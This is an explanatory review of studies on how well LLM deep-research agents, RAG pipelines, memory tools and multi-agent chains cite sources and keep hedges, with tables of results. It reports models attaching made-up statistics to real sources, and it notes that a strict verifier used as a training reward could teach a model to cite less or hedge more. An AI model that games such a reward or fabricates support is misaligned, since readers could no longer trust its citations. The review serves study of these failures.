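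The paper reports 130 questions, but its success rates for each model, such as 16.7 and 83.3 percent, fit 30 questions and not 130. The ranking of models with similar scores could easily change in a larger test.

The scoring may also be too strict. For example, a writer might cite both trials' reports for the sentence "The 2024 trial had 212 participants and the 2025 trial had 5,000", with a link to each. ALCE joins the sources before checking, so recall and precision would both be 1. Onweller and colleagues check each link separately, and a strict judge would fail both links because neither report supports the whole sentence. Their program also assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the writer may not have meant it to cover them all.

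### More searching, less support

Onweller and colleagues tested whether longer searches help by limiting two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls (single actions such as running a search). The table shows the percentage of citations that supported their claims.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
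| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The average drop given in the abstract as about 42 percent is actually about 42 percentage points, the average of a 62-point drop for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point drop for Claude. Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92 percent throughout. The paper's explanation is information overload, in which a model with many sources mixes up which source each fact came from.

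That is plausible, but the scoring method could account for part of the decline. A longer search gives the model more sources to combine in one sentence, and checking each link separately penalizes sentences that rely on several sources together. The samples also look small. Claude's results at 50 calls could come from as few as 49 citations. In the main test, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7 percent, higher than at any limit above two calls in this test, even though the leading models made 73 to 211 calls in the main test. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to dismiss, but the exact curve isn't reliable.

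Reading more of each source may improve citation accuracy, the opposite of the effect of finding more sources. Chaganti had Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, write cited answers to 63 research questions. When the model saw the first 1,500 characters of each source instead of the first 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 45 to 58 percent. At 1,500 characters, this share did not change when the model was given papers that human authors had cited on the same topic instead of papers found by a search, but the model did cite more of the right papers.

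These percentages leave out sentences without citations, which made up 54 percent of the text in the 1,500-character condition with searched sources. If 46 percent of sentences had citations and 58 percent of those were supported, about 27 percent of all sentences had a supporting citation. Some sentences need no citation, but a system could raise its score on cited claims by citing fewer sentences. ALCE's recall would count every uncited sentence as a failure.

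### Which agent introduces the error

Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher extracts material from web pages, a researcher writes notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A bad citation in the final report may have passed through all three agents.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, developed a way to trace such errors by comparing each agent's output only with what that agent received. Suppose the orchestrator receives three notes: "Drug X may reduce relapse [1]", "Drug X causes nausea [2]", and "A larger trial is under way", which has no citation. It could make four kinds of error:

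- Hallucination: it writes "Drug X halves relapse [1]", which no note supports.
- Reliance on uncited input: it repeats that a larger trial is under way.
- Uncited output: it writes "Drug X may reduce relapse" and drops the citation.
- Insufficient citations: it combines the claims about relapse and nausea but cites only [1].

Under this scheme, changing "may reduce" to "reduces" should count as a hallucination if the judge, GPT-5 mini, detects the change. On a set of 50 sentences, the method's labels matched human labels 76 percent of the time.

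The team applied it to three leading open-source systems on 20 research questions. "Citation recall" here is the share of sentences needing a citation that were supported by the sources they cited.

| System | Citation recall | Errors traced to the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
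| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors in the final report were lost or incomplete citations for claims that the agent's notes supported. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, typically attached a precise made-up statistic to a real source.

In AI-Q, the researcher made mistakes in 71 percent of the sentences sampled from its own work, compared with 31 percent for the orchestrator. The orchestrator still accounts for a large share of the errors in the report, partly because many of the researcher's mistakes never reached it. The tracing also starts at the orchestrator and stops at the first error found, so a sentence with errors from both agents counts only against the orchestrator.

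Agents that handled one document at a time did best. Mistakes appeared in 4 percent of the passages that AI-Q's searcher copied from single pages, but in 62 percent of the sentences it wrote to summarize several pages. MS-Agent's error rate for summaries of single pages was under 1 percent. The agents used models of different strength, so the number of documents may not be the only cause.

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q separately. One gave the orchestrator the copied passages instead of the researcher's notes, and the other told it not to use information without a citation. Each raised citation recall from about 65 to 70 percent on 50 questions without lowering the quality of the reports. The standard errors are three to four points, so the gain in recall could partly be chance. Using the copied passages also raised precision from 88 to 94 percent, which is a somewhat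 clearer improvement.

### Cheap and expensive verifiers

Checking every citation in a long report with a leading model can be expensive. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) compared eight models as citation checkers. They used the same relevance and support checks as Onweller and colleagues, and the two papers share several authors. They built one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes, and planted errors in about 60 percent of its claims, which gave 624 claim-citation pairs. Six models proposed the reference labels, and a person reviewed them all.

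The table shows F1 scores for recognizing good citations, with each model's cost as a multiple of the cheapest.

| Verifier | Relative cost | F1, relevance | F1, support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.8 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.5 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
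| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

More expensive models were little or no better at judging citations. GPT-5-mini judged relevance best, at less than a twentieth of the cost of Claude Opus 4.6, and the confidence intervals of all eight models overlapped on support.

The verifiers rejected about 86 percent of the subtlest planted errors and nearly all of the plainest, such as reversed claims. Their main fault was rejecting good citations. When judging support, they wrongly rejected between 18 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) and 47 percent (GPT-OSS-120B) of the citations that the reviewer had accepted. Leung and colleagues warn that using such a verifier to reward a model during training could teach the model to cite less or hedge more.

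The same fault would make deep research systems look worse than they are. Suppose 80 percent of a report's citations support their claims, and a verifier accepts 70 percent of the good citations and 5 percent of the bad ones. The measured support rate would be 57 percent, close to what several models scored in the 14-model test. But this fault can't explain the worst results. Even if the verifier wrongly rejected 47 percent of good citations, a score of 17 percent would mean that at most about a third of all citations were good.

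The size of the fault is uncertain because everything comes from one artificial report. The labels may also be too strict. About 40 percent of the claims had no planted error, yet only 18 percent of the pairs counted as supported, so roughly half of the untouched claims must have failed. The test also wasn't about certainty, since none of its 19 kinds of planted error is specifically a missing hedge, though they include overgeneralization and exaggerated numbers. The instructions are to check whether "facts, numbers, dates, and claims" match the page or are consistent with it, and a lenient verifier could decide that "reduces" is consistent with "may reduce".

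### Medical answers

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 made up 29 percent of the references it gave for medical systematic reviews and Google's Bard made up 91 percent. Later work tested whether real sources support the text that cites them. *When fluency outpaces provenance* describes one such test, SourceCheckup, which compared the medical statements in models' answers with the sources they cited. The sources did not always fully support the statements, even when the links were valid and the model had retrieved documents before answering.

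The same article also covers whether a source is good enough for the reader's purpose, which citation scores don't measure. It lists the study's design, date and population among the things to check. "Drug X may reduce relapse", with a working link to the Lindqvist trial, would get full marks for recall and precision, but a doctor treating a teenager would still need to know the trial's population and grade.

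## Tracing a claim to its source after compression

A citation is most useful when it leads to the text that the model actually read. Many systems complicate this by shortening the documents first, which cuts costs and leaves room for more material. Such a system works in four steps:

1. It retrieves passages that seem relevant to the question.
2. A compressor shortens them into numbered items.
3. A language model, the generator, reads the items and writes an answer.
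4. The generator adds the number of an item to each sentence as a citation.

Suppose the system retrieves the passage about the Lindqvist trial and the compressor model turns it into item 1, "Drug X reduces relapse." The generator then writes "Drug X reduces relapse [1]". The answer matches item 1 exactly, but the compressor wrote item 1, so the citation refers to a summary instead of the trial report. Unless the system recorded which passage item 1 came from, a reader who follows the citation finds only the compressor's sentence, which omits the "may" in the original passage.

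### Six ways of preparing the sources

Mody (2026), in *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured how often this happens. The generator was always Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and it received the sources in one of six forms:

- uncompressed
- reranked, keeping only the pieces of text that a small model scored as most relevant
- extracted, keeping the sentences closest in meaning to the question
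- extracted and clustered, which keeps one sentence from each group of near-duplicates, word for word, and cites the whole group
- summarized by RECOMP, a model trained to condense retrieved text
- pruned by LLMLingua-2, which deletes individual words and word pieces.

The first four forms included a record of where each item came from, but the last two did not. A developer could have kept one for the pruned text, since every remaining word comes from the source.

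The questions came from two datasets. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, each with five retrieved passages, and QASPER has questions about research papers, each with the whole paper as its source. The comparisons cover the 944 ASQA questions and 976 QASPER questions on which every form ran without errors.

Mody scored each citation twice using the ALCE definition of precision from the previous section, comparing the answer once with the items the generator saw ("emitted" precision) and once with the original sentences ("grounded" precision). If an item has no record of its source, a program searches the ten source snippets that share the most words with the item and keeps any that an entailment model accepts as supporting the whole item. If the program finds none, the citation scores zero.

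The table shows the results when each method was set to keep a quarter of the text. The answer score measures how often the expected answers appeared word for word.

| Method | Text kept, ASQA | Emitted, ASQA | Grounded, ASQA | Answer score, ASQA | Emitted, QASPER | Grounded, QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 100% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Reranked | 20% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
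| Extracted | 26% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Extracted and clustered | 26% | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| RECOMP summary | 8% | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| LLMLingua-2 pruning | 26% | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.11 |

On ASQA, citations to RECOMP's summaries had a precision of 0.86 against the summaries and 0.12 against the sources. The uncompressed text scored 0.51, so a developer who checked citations only against the summaries would conclude that compression had improved them. For whole claims, the entailment model classified 17 percent as unsupported by the summaries and 88 percent as unsupported by the recovered sources.

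With extraction, grounded precision stayed between 0.42 and 0.49 as the share of text kept fell from 51 to 6 percent, but the answer score fell from 0.32 to 0.15. Pruning got worse on both measures as the text shrank, with grounded precision falling from 0.16 to 0.03. Clustering near-duplicates gave clearly better precision than plain extraction in only one of eight comparisons.

### How much of the gap is real

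Answers can be true even when the grounded score is low. In one of Mody's examples, the generator wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited a summary that gave the same number. The number could well have been in the retrieved passages, but the system had no recorded link to them.

The recovery search can also miss sources, because a single snippet has to support the whole item. Suppose RECOMP had written "A 2024 trial by the Lindqvist group found that Drug X may reduce relapse." This is accurate, but the date is in one sentence of the passage and the finding is in the next, so a citation to either one would score zero. On ASQA, the search found a supporting snippet for only about 41 percent of RECOMP's items. The rest could include invented content, accurate combinations like this one, and mistakes by the entailment model, and the study can't separate them.

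These numbers are also hard to reconcile. If a snippet supports an item and the item supports the answer, the snippet should support the answer too. With one citation per item, a recovery rate of 41 percent and an emitted precision of 86 percent would imply a grounded precision of at least 27 percent, more than twice the measured 12 percent. The answers may never have cited some of the recovered items, but inconsistent judgments by the entailment model could also be lowering the measured grounded precision.

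The same entailment model recovered the sources and scored the citations, so its errors could compound. Mody therefore had a second, larger model rescore 100 questions from each dataset. For RECOMP on ASQA, it scored the citations 0.78 against the summaries and 0.14 against sources it had selected itself. So the gap doesn't depend on one model, although both models chose from the same ten snippets under the same rule. On pruned text from QASPER, they agreed on only half of the recovery decisions. No person checked the scores, so the size of the gap is much less certain than the fact that it is large.

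The methods also compressed by very different amounts. RECOMP's summaries were about the same length whatever the target, and on QASPER they kept only 1.5 percent of the text when the target was 25 percent. On ASQA they kept 8 percent, so it is fairer to compare them with extraction at 6 and 11 percent. RECOMP's answer score was 0.29, against 0.15 to 0.19 for extraction, but its grounded precision was 0.12, against 0.42 to 0.49. At similar lengths, the summaries preserved more of the answers but fewer of the links to the source.

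A developer who needs short summaries could compress each passage separately and store the passage's address with its summary. Readers could then check the passage, but the address would not guarantee that the passage supports the summary. Mody did not test this approach.

### Finding the step that introduced an error

Some systems summarize in several stages, for example by chapter and then by book. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) traces a claim in the final text back through these stages. A model selects sentences that bear on the claim from the texts one step earlier and judges whether they support it. It then repeats the process on the texts those sentences were based on until it reaches the original documents.

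If a trial report has "Drug X may reduce relapse", but a model's note on it and the final report both have "Drug X reduces relapse", the claim passes against the note and fails against the trial report. The model must therefore have dropped the hedge when it wrote the note. In principle, the method should catch a lost hedge, because a claim fails if the source only weakly implies it.

VeriTrail with GPT-4o checked 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. It caught 71 percent of the claims that lacked full support, and 76 percent of its flags were correct. The best of the simpler methods, which retrieved passages straight from the books, caught almost as many, but only 40 percent of its flags were correct. In answers drawn from 1,479 news articles, VeriTrail caught only 56 percent of such claims. It also needs every intermediate text, and one of the systems tested produced more than 100,000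 of them.

### Attaching sources before writing

A system can instead record the source of each claim before it writes anything. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, does this for summaries of several news articles about the same event. The method, called CAMS, has six steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the claims in each article. It rewrites each one to make sense on its own and copies the words from the article that support it.
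2. **Locate.** A program finds the copied quote in the article and stores its position. It first looks for an exact match, then for a close one, and drops the claim if it finds neither. The model doesn't report positions itself because models often miscount them.
3. **Cluster.** The system groups claims from different articles that have similar meanings. An entailment model confirms a merge only if each claim implies the other. Every cluster gets an identifier and keeps the positions of all its quotes.
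4. **Select.** A small statistical model favours clusters that seem important and that their own quotes support. The program also avoids choosing clusters that repeat one another.
5. **Rewrite.** A language model turns the selected claims into prose and must end every sentence with identifiers, such as [g3, g7].
6. **Verify.** An entailment model checks each sentence, and each separate fact in it, against the quoted text. The system tries up to two repairs and then deletes any sentence that still fails.

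In Guan's example, three articles reported in different words that a drug recall was Class I, the most severe kind. CAMS merged the three claims into one cluster, so a single identifier led to all three passages. One of those articles also reported that the company blamed a solvent supplier for the contamination, while a fourth reported that investigators had traced it to the company's own plant. CAMS marked these claims as contradictory and kept both.

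### A guaranteed link without guaranteed support

Every sentence in a CAMS summary can be traced to specific source text, because a stored table connects each identifier to its quotes and the program deletes sentences without a valid identifier. This holds even if every model in the system performs badly. But the table can't guarantee that the quote supports the sentence, and Guan lists five ways it might not. The examples below use the invented trial.

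| Failure | Example | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quote | The quote has "may reduce" and the claim has "reduces" | 10%, or 6% after filtering |
| The model adds the wrong context | "The group" becomes the name of a different group | 12% |
| The program finds the wrong place | The same words appear earlier, about another trial | 4% |
| The system merges different claims | "May reduce" joins another paper's "reduces" | 3% |
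| The verifier makes a mistake | It accepts "reduces" on the basis of "may reduce" | Not measured directly |

For the last failure, Guan reports how accurately the model detects contradictions, not how accurately it checks support. Human ratings are a better guide to which unsupported claims the verifier misses. Three paid annotators judged 255 claims from finished summaries and found that the cited text fully supported 89 percent of them.

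The design is particularly weak at preserving hedges. The model that writes the summary receives the rewritten claims but not the quotes, so it can't restore a "may" that the first step dropped. The support checks during selection and after writing could catch the loss, but Guan did not measure how often they did. A reader who checked the quote would see that the hedge had been dropped.

### What the claims and clusters added

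Guan's main tests used MultiNews, a collection of news stories with an average of 2.8 articles each. The comparison systems were an ordinary model that cited whole passages and a method, described below, that selects pieces of the source before writing. All three systems used Claude Opus 4.8.

| System | Citation precision | Claims fully supported, human ratings | Seconds to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
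| Whole passages | 59% | 68% | 31 |
| Source pieces selected first | 76% | 82% | 14 |
| CAMS | 84% | 89% | 9 |

Annotators checked CAMS claims 3.4 times as fast as claims that cited whole passages. Most of the time saved came from citing a short piece of text, which the second system also does. CAMS's citations were even shorter, so its further gain over that system may have little to do with organizing the text into claims.

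Clustering had a clearer benefit. Guan took 450 statements from human-written summaries, each supported by at least two articles, and tested whether systems could find the sources. CAMS found 64 percent of them with clustering and 31 percent without it. The method that selects pieces first found 38 percent. Of the citations CAMS gave, 75 percent were correct, compared with 61 percent for the select-first method. Automatically adding a second article to every citation would have found 57 percent of the sources, but only 55 percent of the citations would have been correct. Because the systems were given the statements, the test measures how well they find sources, not how well they write.

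CAMS also reported more of the disagreements between articles. On 245 stories with about ten articles each, it presented both sides of 61 percent of the conflicts annotators had identified, compared with 22 percent for the method that selects pieces first and 18 percent for the ordinary model. It attributed the sides to the right sources 73 percent of the time. An ordinary summary usually gave one version as if the articles agreed, which removes the uncertainty that appears only when the articles are compared.

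To test whether attaching sources first makes citations more accurate, Guan ran a version of CAMS that wrote the summary without identifiers and then searched the same clusters for support. Its precision was 79 percent, compared with 84 percent for the full system. Guan considers these close and concludes that the accuracy does not come from the order. However, the five-point difference is more than half of CAMS's lead over the method that selects pieces first, so attaching sources first may still help modestly. The order had a clearer effect on coverage, since searching afterwards left 11 percent of sentences without a citation.

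These results come from one author's experiments on English news. They also depend on how accurately the model copies. With Llama 3.1 70B, the program located about 90 percent of the quotes, compared with 97 percent for Claude.

### Selecting source text first

For comparison, Guan used a method from *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024). A model first marks relevant pieces of the source, some shorter than a sentence. It then groups the pieces that belong together and writes one sentence from each group, citing the group's pieces as the source. Unlike CAMS, the method cannot record that two pieces from different articles report the same fact.

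Slobodkin and colleagues tested it with an early Gemini model against one that cited whole documents.

| Task and citation | Sentences fully supported | Seconds to check |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, whole documents | 89.3% | 47 |
| Summary, selected pieces | 79.9% | 22 |
| Answer, whole documents | 87.6% | 59 |
| Answer, selected pieces | 94.4% | 35 |

Selected pieces roughly halved the checking time, but they supported fewer sentences in summaries. Of the 109 unsupported sentences, about 42 percent had partial support, and the missing detail was often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. The model had apparently used text around the pieces it was supposed to work from. This failure is fairly mild for a reader, because the rest of the evidence is close to the cited text.

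Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, found a similar problem with very short citations. They divided documents into blocks of 1 to 32 sentences, had four open models cite the blocks by number, and compared citations that covered the same total amount of text. Citation quality was lowest for blocks of one or two sentences and usually highest for blocks of four to eight. The best block size scored a median of 40 percent higher than the smallest, while answer correctness hardly changed.

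Their explanation is that a sentence often depends on its neighbours. For example, a reader who sees "The group found" needs the sentence that names the Lindqvist group. The scoring also somewhat favours larger blocks, because a block counts as relevant if any part of it is. Guan addresses this dependence between sentences by rewriting each claim to stand alone, which keeps the citation short but allows the 12 percent of errors in added context.

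### Quoting word for word

Quotations remove one doubt about a claim, because a program can confirm that the quoted words are in the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models to answer 222 clinical questions from heart and diabetes guidelines and to attach an exact quote to every claim. They then checked whether each quote was genuine and supported the whole claim. The last column of the table also includes claims for which a model judge found the missing evidence in the sections the answering model had read.

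| Model | Claims with a genuine quote | Claims fully supported by their quotes | Including evidence found later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Most models could copy text accurately, but many chose quotes that supported only part of the claim. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should start low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, but attached a quote that recommended the aspirin without the timing. The missing detail was usually in the guideline, so the model had often quoted too little rather than invented something. Explicitly asking for quotes that supported every point helped most models, but some quotes were still incomplete.

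The judge labelled between 2 and 8 percent of the quoted claims in each model's answers as "strength inflation", meaning that the claim was stronger than its quote, such as "must" where the quote had "should". The true rate could be higher, because each faulty claim received only one label, and most were labelled as adding details. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and agreed well with the judge, but the team did not report a separate check for this category. When an answer shows the quote beside the claim, a reader can at least spot the stronger wording without opening the guideline.

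A system can also answer only in quotations. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built such a system for research papers on language processing. It can't turn "may reduce" into "reduces", but it still has to choose where each quotation begins and ends. A quotation that stops just before "and graded the evidence as low-certainty" is exact but omits the grade. This choice is difficult even for good models. On a scale where 100 means an exact match with the words researchers had marked, the best language model scored 48.7 and a much smaller model trained for the task scored 53.6.

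### Readability, answers and the cost of checking

Answers made of quotations are easy to verify but often tiresome to read. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, measured this trade-off by having people compare raw extracts with quoted, paraphrased, condensed and freely expanded answers that GPT-4 wrote from the same source material. As the answers moved further from the source's wording, their perceived usefulness rose by up to 200 percent, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by up to half and people took up to three times as long to check the citations. Newer models may cite freely worded answers better, but checking a paraphrase against its source should still take longer than recognizing a quotation.

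The best balance depends on whether anyone will check the source. Worledge and colleagues surveyed 200 people and found that, for high-stakes questions, they preferred search engines to chatbots without citations, partly because they could see where the information came from. For a treatment guideline, a readable sentence with a full quote underneath seems worth the extra space. A casual question may need only the answer, and in that case Mody's results favour a short summary over an extract of similar length.

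The layout of the sources can also make checking easier. In *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave people the same links between summaries and sources in different layouts. Arranging the source documents on a two-dimensional canvas improved accuracy and reduced workload compared with a plain list, mostly by helping people find the relevant documents.

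Better links also take more money and time to produce. CAMS costs about eight times as much as an ordinary summary and takes 75 seconds instead of 10. It saves a reader 22 seconds on each claim they check, so checking three claims makes up for the extra time.

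## Repeated rewriting and merged sources

A claim often passes through more than one model. One program might summarize a trial report, a second might shorten that summary for a newsletter, and a third might combine the newsletter with other pages to answer a question. Each later program works from the previous one's wording. If two versions of the same claim reach the third program, they can look like separate evidence.

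### Five paraphrases in a row

Belem and colleagues had five models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase their own output, for five rounds. The judge compared every version with the original sentence rather than with the version before it.

In scientific findings, most of the change in certainty came in the first round of rewriting, and the shares made more or less certain then levelled off. In radiology sentences, the share made more certain kept growing, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 20 percent after one round to 40 percent after five. The share made less certain hardly grew and stayed under 15 percent for every model except Llama 3.3.

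Claude's rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent over five rounds, but each later round added fewer strengthened sentences than the first. If every round had strengthened 20 percent of the sentences still intact, and no round had undone a change, 67 percent would have been stronger than the original by the end (1 − 0.8⁵). Going from 20 to 40 percent over the last four rounds takes a net loss of only about 7 percent of the intact sentences per round. So a sentence still intact after the first paraphrase usually stayed intact in the next round.

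Belem and colleagues suggest that later rounds of rewriting have more to weaken in radiology text because it contains more expressions of certainty or doubt, with 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the scientific findings. A sentence such as "this may represent a possible early pneumonia" can lose "possible" in the first round and "may" in the third, whereas a finding with a single "suggests" has only one hedge to lose. They add that the difference in density doesn't establish the cause. The difference may also partly reflect the sample, since the team chose half of the radiology sentences because they contained such expressions. Comparing sentences with one hedge to sentences with several would be a better test.

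In these chains, each model rewrote only its own text, always with the same instruction. Chains in ordinary use mix models and tasks, and most also shorten the text. There is also no human baseline, because earlier research on science communication followed findings from papers to press releases to news, and the task changes at every stage.

### Summaries of summaries

An agent on a long task eventually has more history than the model can read at once. A common solution is to keep a running summary and add new material to it, so each summary is written from the previous one. Agents that work in teams do something similar when one summarizes its work in a short note for the next.

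*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured what such notes lose, using 56 small text games whose hidden rules fit into 300 characters. Either a single agent played eight times and kept its whole history, or eight agents played once each, passing only a 300-character note to the next. All six models learned less in the chain of agents, which after eight plays had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

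Two further conditions separated the causes of the loss. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier games, the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did not itself hurt performance. When each agent still received only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could read the complete record, the chain recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss in the games where the loss was largest. The loss therefore came mostly from summarizing earlier summaries, and less from the length limit. Telling the writer to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, changed little.

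The notes in this study were about rules that the agents had to work out, and a writer who hasn't understood a rule can't pass it on. A hedge is easier to pass on because the writer can copy it from the source. The practical advice still seems to apply to hedges, since a model that writes each new summary from the original report can restore a "may" that is missing from an earlier summary.

### Conversations stored as facts

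Memory products such as mem0 and LangMem let an agent keep information from one conversation to the next. A model reads the conversation and extracts short, self-contained statements, which the product stores. In a later session, the product finds the statements that seem relevant and adds them to the model's prompt. The agent then works from these statements rather than the original conversation.

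*Manufactured Confidence* tested both products on conversations in which someone mentioned in passing that a colleague, Alice, had become an administrator. Both products updated their records when a later message in the same conversation corrected this. When Alice lost the role but nobody mentioned it in the conversation, both products still recorded the promotion as fact in all four conversations tested, without indicating that the remark had been tentative or might be out of date.

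In FACTWASH, Kwon ran mem0 on fifteen short invented sources, ten containing hearsay and five stating a fact firmly. mem0 stored nothing for two of the hearsay sources, and Kwon's word-list tool flagged five of the other eight notes for lost qualifiers or similar faults (62 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 31 to 86). One source contained a rumour that Alice now had administrator access. mem0 stored the access as a fact and added that the promotion came in late July or early August, a date not in the source. The tool also wrongly flagged one of the five notes from the firm sources. Results vary from run to run, and in another run mem0 stored nothing for the same rumour.

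In *Explicit, Not Longer*, Kwon writes that 55 percent of notes drawn from hearsay lost the claim's standing, compared with 7 percent of notes drawn from business email, but these percentages cover only notes that a labeller had already judged bad (the FACTWASH counts given earlier, 11 of 20 and 2 of 29). The rates among all notes are much lower. Of the 94 email notes with usable labels, 2, or about 2 percent, were bad because they had lost a qualifier. Even that is probably too high for email in general, because half of the sample came from notes that the tool had flagged. The 20 bad hearsay notes appear to come from a set of 44, which would make the hearsay rate 11 of 44, or 25 percent. Kwon wrote those conversations to contain hearsay, so the rate for a typical office chat should be lower.

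In the other 27 bad email notes, the claim itself was wrong. One email asked two people, Lynn and Steve, whether the logistics department could build a report. In the stored note, this became a claim that Lynn works with Steve in logistics, which wasn't in the email. Kwon also built a detector for added content. It caught 8 of the 27 notes, and 6 of the 14 notes it flagged were false positives. For an agent that reads business email, invented facts look like a bigger problem than lost hedges, at least with the one extraction prompt that Kwon used.

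### A manager's hedge in a chain of agents

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built a simulated company to see how errors arise between agents. In one scenario, a customer wants an 18 percent discount. A finance manager says in a meeting that the discount looks acceptable based on the numbers, but this is only a personal view. The decision belongs to a pricing committee, which nobody has asked. One agent summarizes the meeting transcript. Others use the summary to update the customer record, the sales forecast and a draft email, and a sales agent decides whether to send the email.

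The team ran the scenario 150 times, with ten models and five variations in the conditions. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged every document and had to quote the words that supported its verdict. The first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 cases that the judge could score. Only three of those summaries misstated whether anyone had made a decision. That error became common at the next step, the customer record, where it appeared in 43 of 150 runs.

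In 38 runs, or 25 percent, the customer received an email that misstated whether the discount had been approved or submitted for approval. Agents sent only about 100 emails in total, so nearly two in five were wrong. In 60 of the 96 runs where a mistake appeared, later agents corrected or stopped it before the customer saw it, most often when the sales agent decided what to send.

The judge found the hedge missing less often further down the chain, in 55 percent of customer records and 36 percent of final emails. The agents that wrote those documents never saw the transcript, so they can't have recovered the manager's words. The judge probably accepted other signs of doubt, such as a note that approval was pending. The 137 summaries had therefore lost the manager's hedge, but may have kept other signs that the matter was open.

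*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for such losses. Agents pass one another finished products, such as a search query or a filled-in field, that record the choice an agent made but not how uncertain it was. An agent that nearly chose something else will produce the same query as one that was sure. Shi and colleagues propose attaching some of the model's internal activations to each decision so that the next agent could take the uncertainty into account.

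The customer record in the discount scenario fits this description. Its status field had four options, none of which meant that one manager was in favour and the committee hadn't been asked, and its notes field was limited to 200 characters. Adding four fields for details of the approval didn't help. With them, 12 of 30 runs ended in a wrong email, compared with 9 of 30 under the standard conditions. Ma and colleagues suspect that the agents took filled-in approval fields as a sign that someone had done the review. With 30 runs in each condition, the difference could also be due to chance.

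All ten models sent at least one wrong email, at rates from 7 to 60 percent, so the failure isn't a quirk of one developer's model. The 94 percent figure is harder to generalize. The team designed the scenario to expose this risk, with an absent committee, a cramped record and, in most runs, a looming deadline, and the 146 summaries described essentially the same meeting. They are good evidence that models drop this particular hedge, but weak evidence about how often models drop hedges in meetings generally. Testing sixty different meetings would be more informative than another 150 runs of this one.

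### One study counted twice

So far, each claim has followed a single path. When several reports are merged, a model needs information about where they came from to weigh their combined evidence.

New evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

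Suppose the odds that Drug X reduces relapse start at 1 to 1, and the Lindqvist trial has a likelihood ratio of 4. The trial raises the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. Two models then summarize the trial without naming it, and a third model treats the summaries as separate findings. It multiplies the odds by 4 twice and reaches 16 to 1, or 94 percent, even though both summaries describe the same patients.

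For two reports, A and B, the correct rule is:

likelihood ratio of A and B together = ratio of A × ratio of B given A.

If B only restates A, it would agree with A whether or not the drug works, so the second factor is 1. If B is a separate trial of the same quality, the factor is 4. If the two reports share some of their data, the factor is between 1 and 4, and the table uses 2 as an example.

| What the two summaries describe | Second factor | Odds | Probability |
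|---|---|---|---|
| The same trial | 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Two trials with some patients in common | 2 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| Two separate trials | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

A reader needs provenance to know which row applies, because two statements that "Drug X reduces relapse" are consistent with all three rows. Always counting matching statements as one piece of evidence would avoid the inflated figure, but it would give 80 percent even when the statements come from two separate trials, which justify 94 percent.

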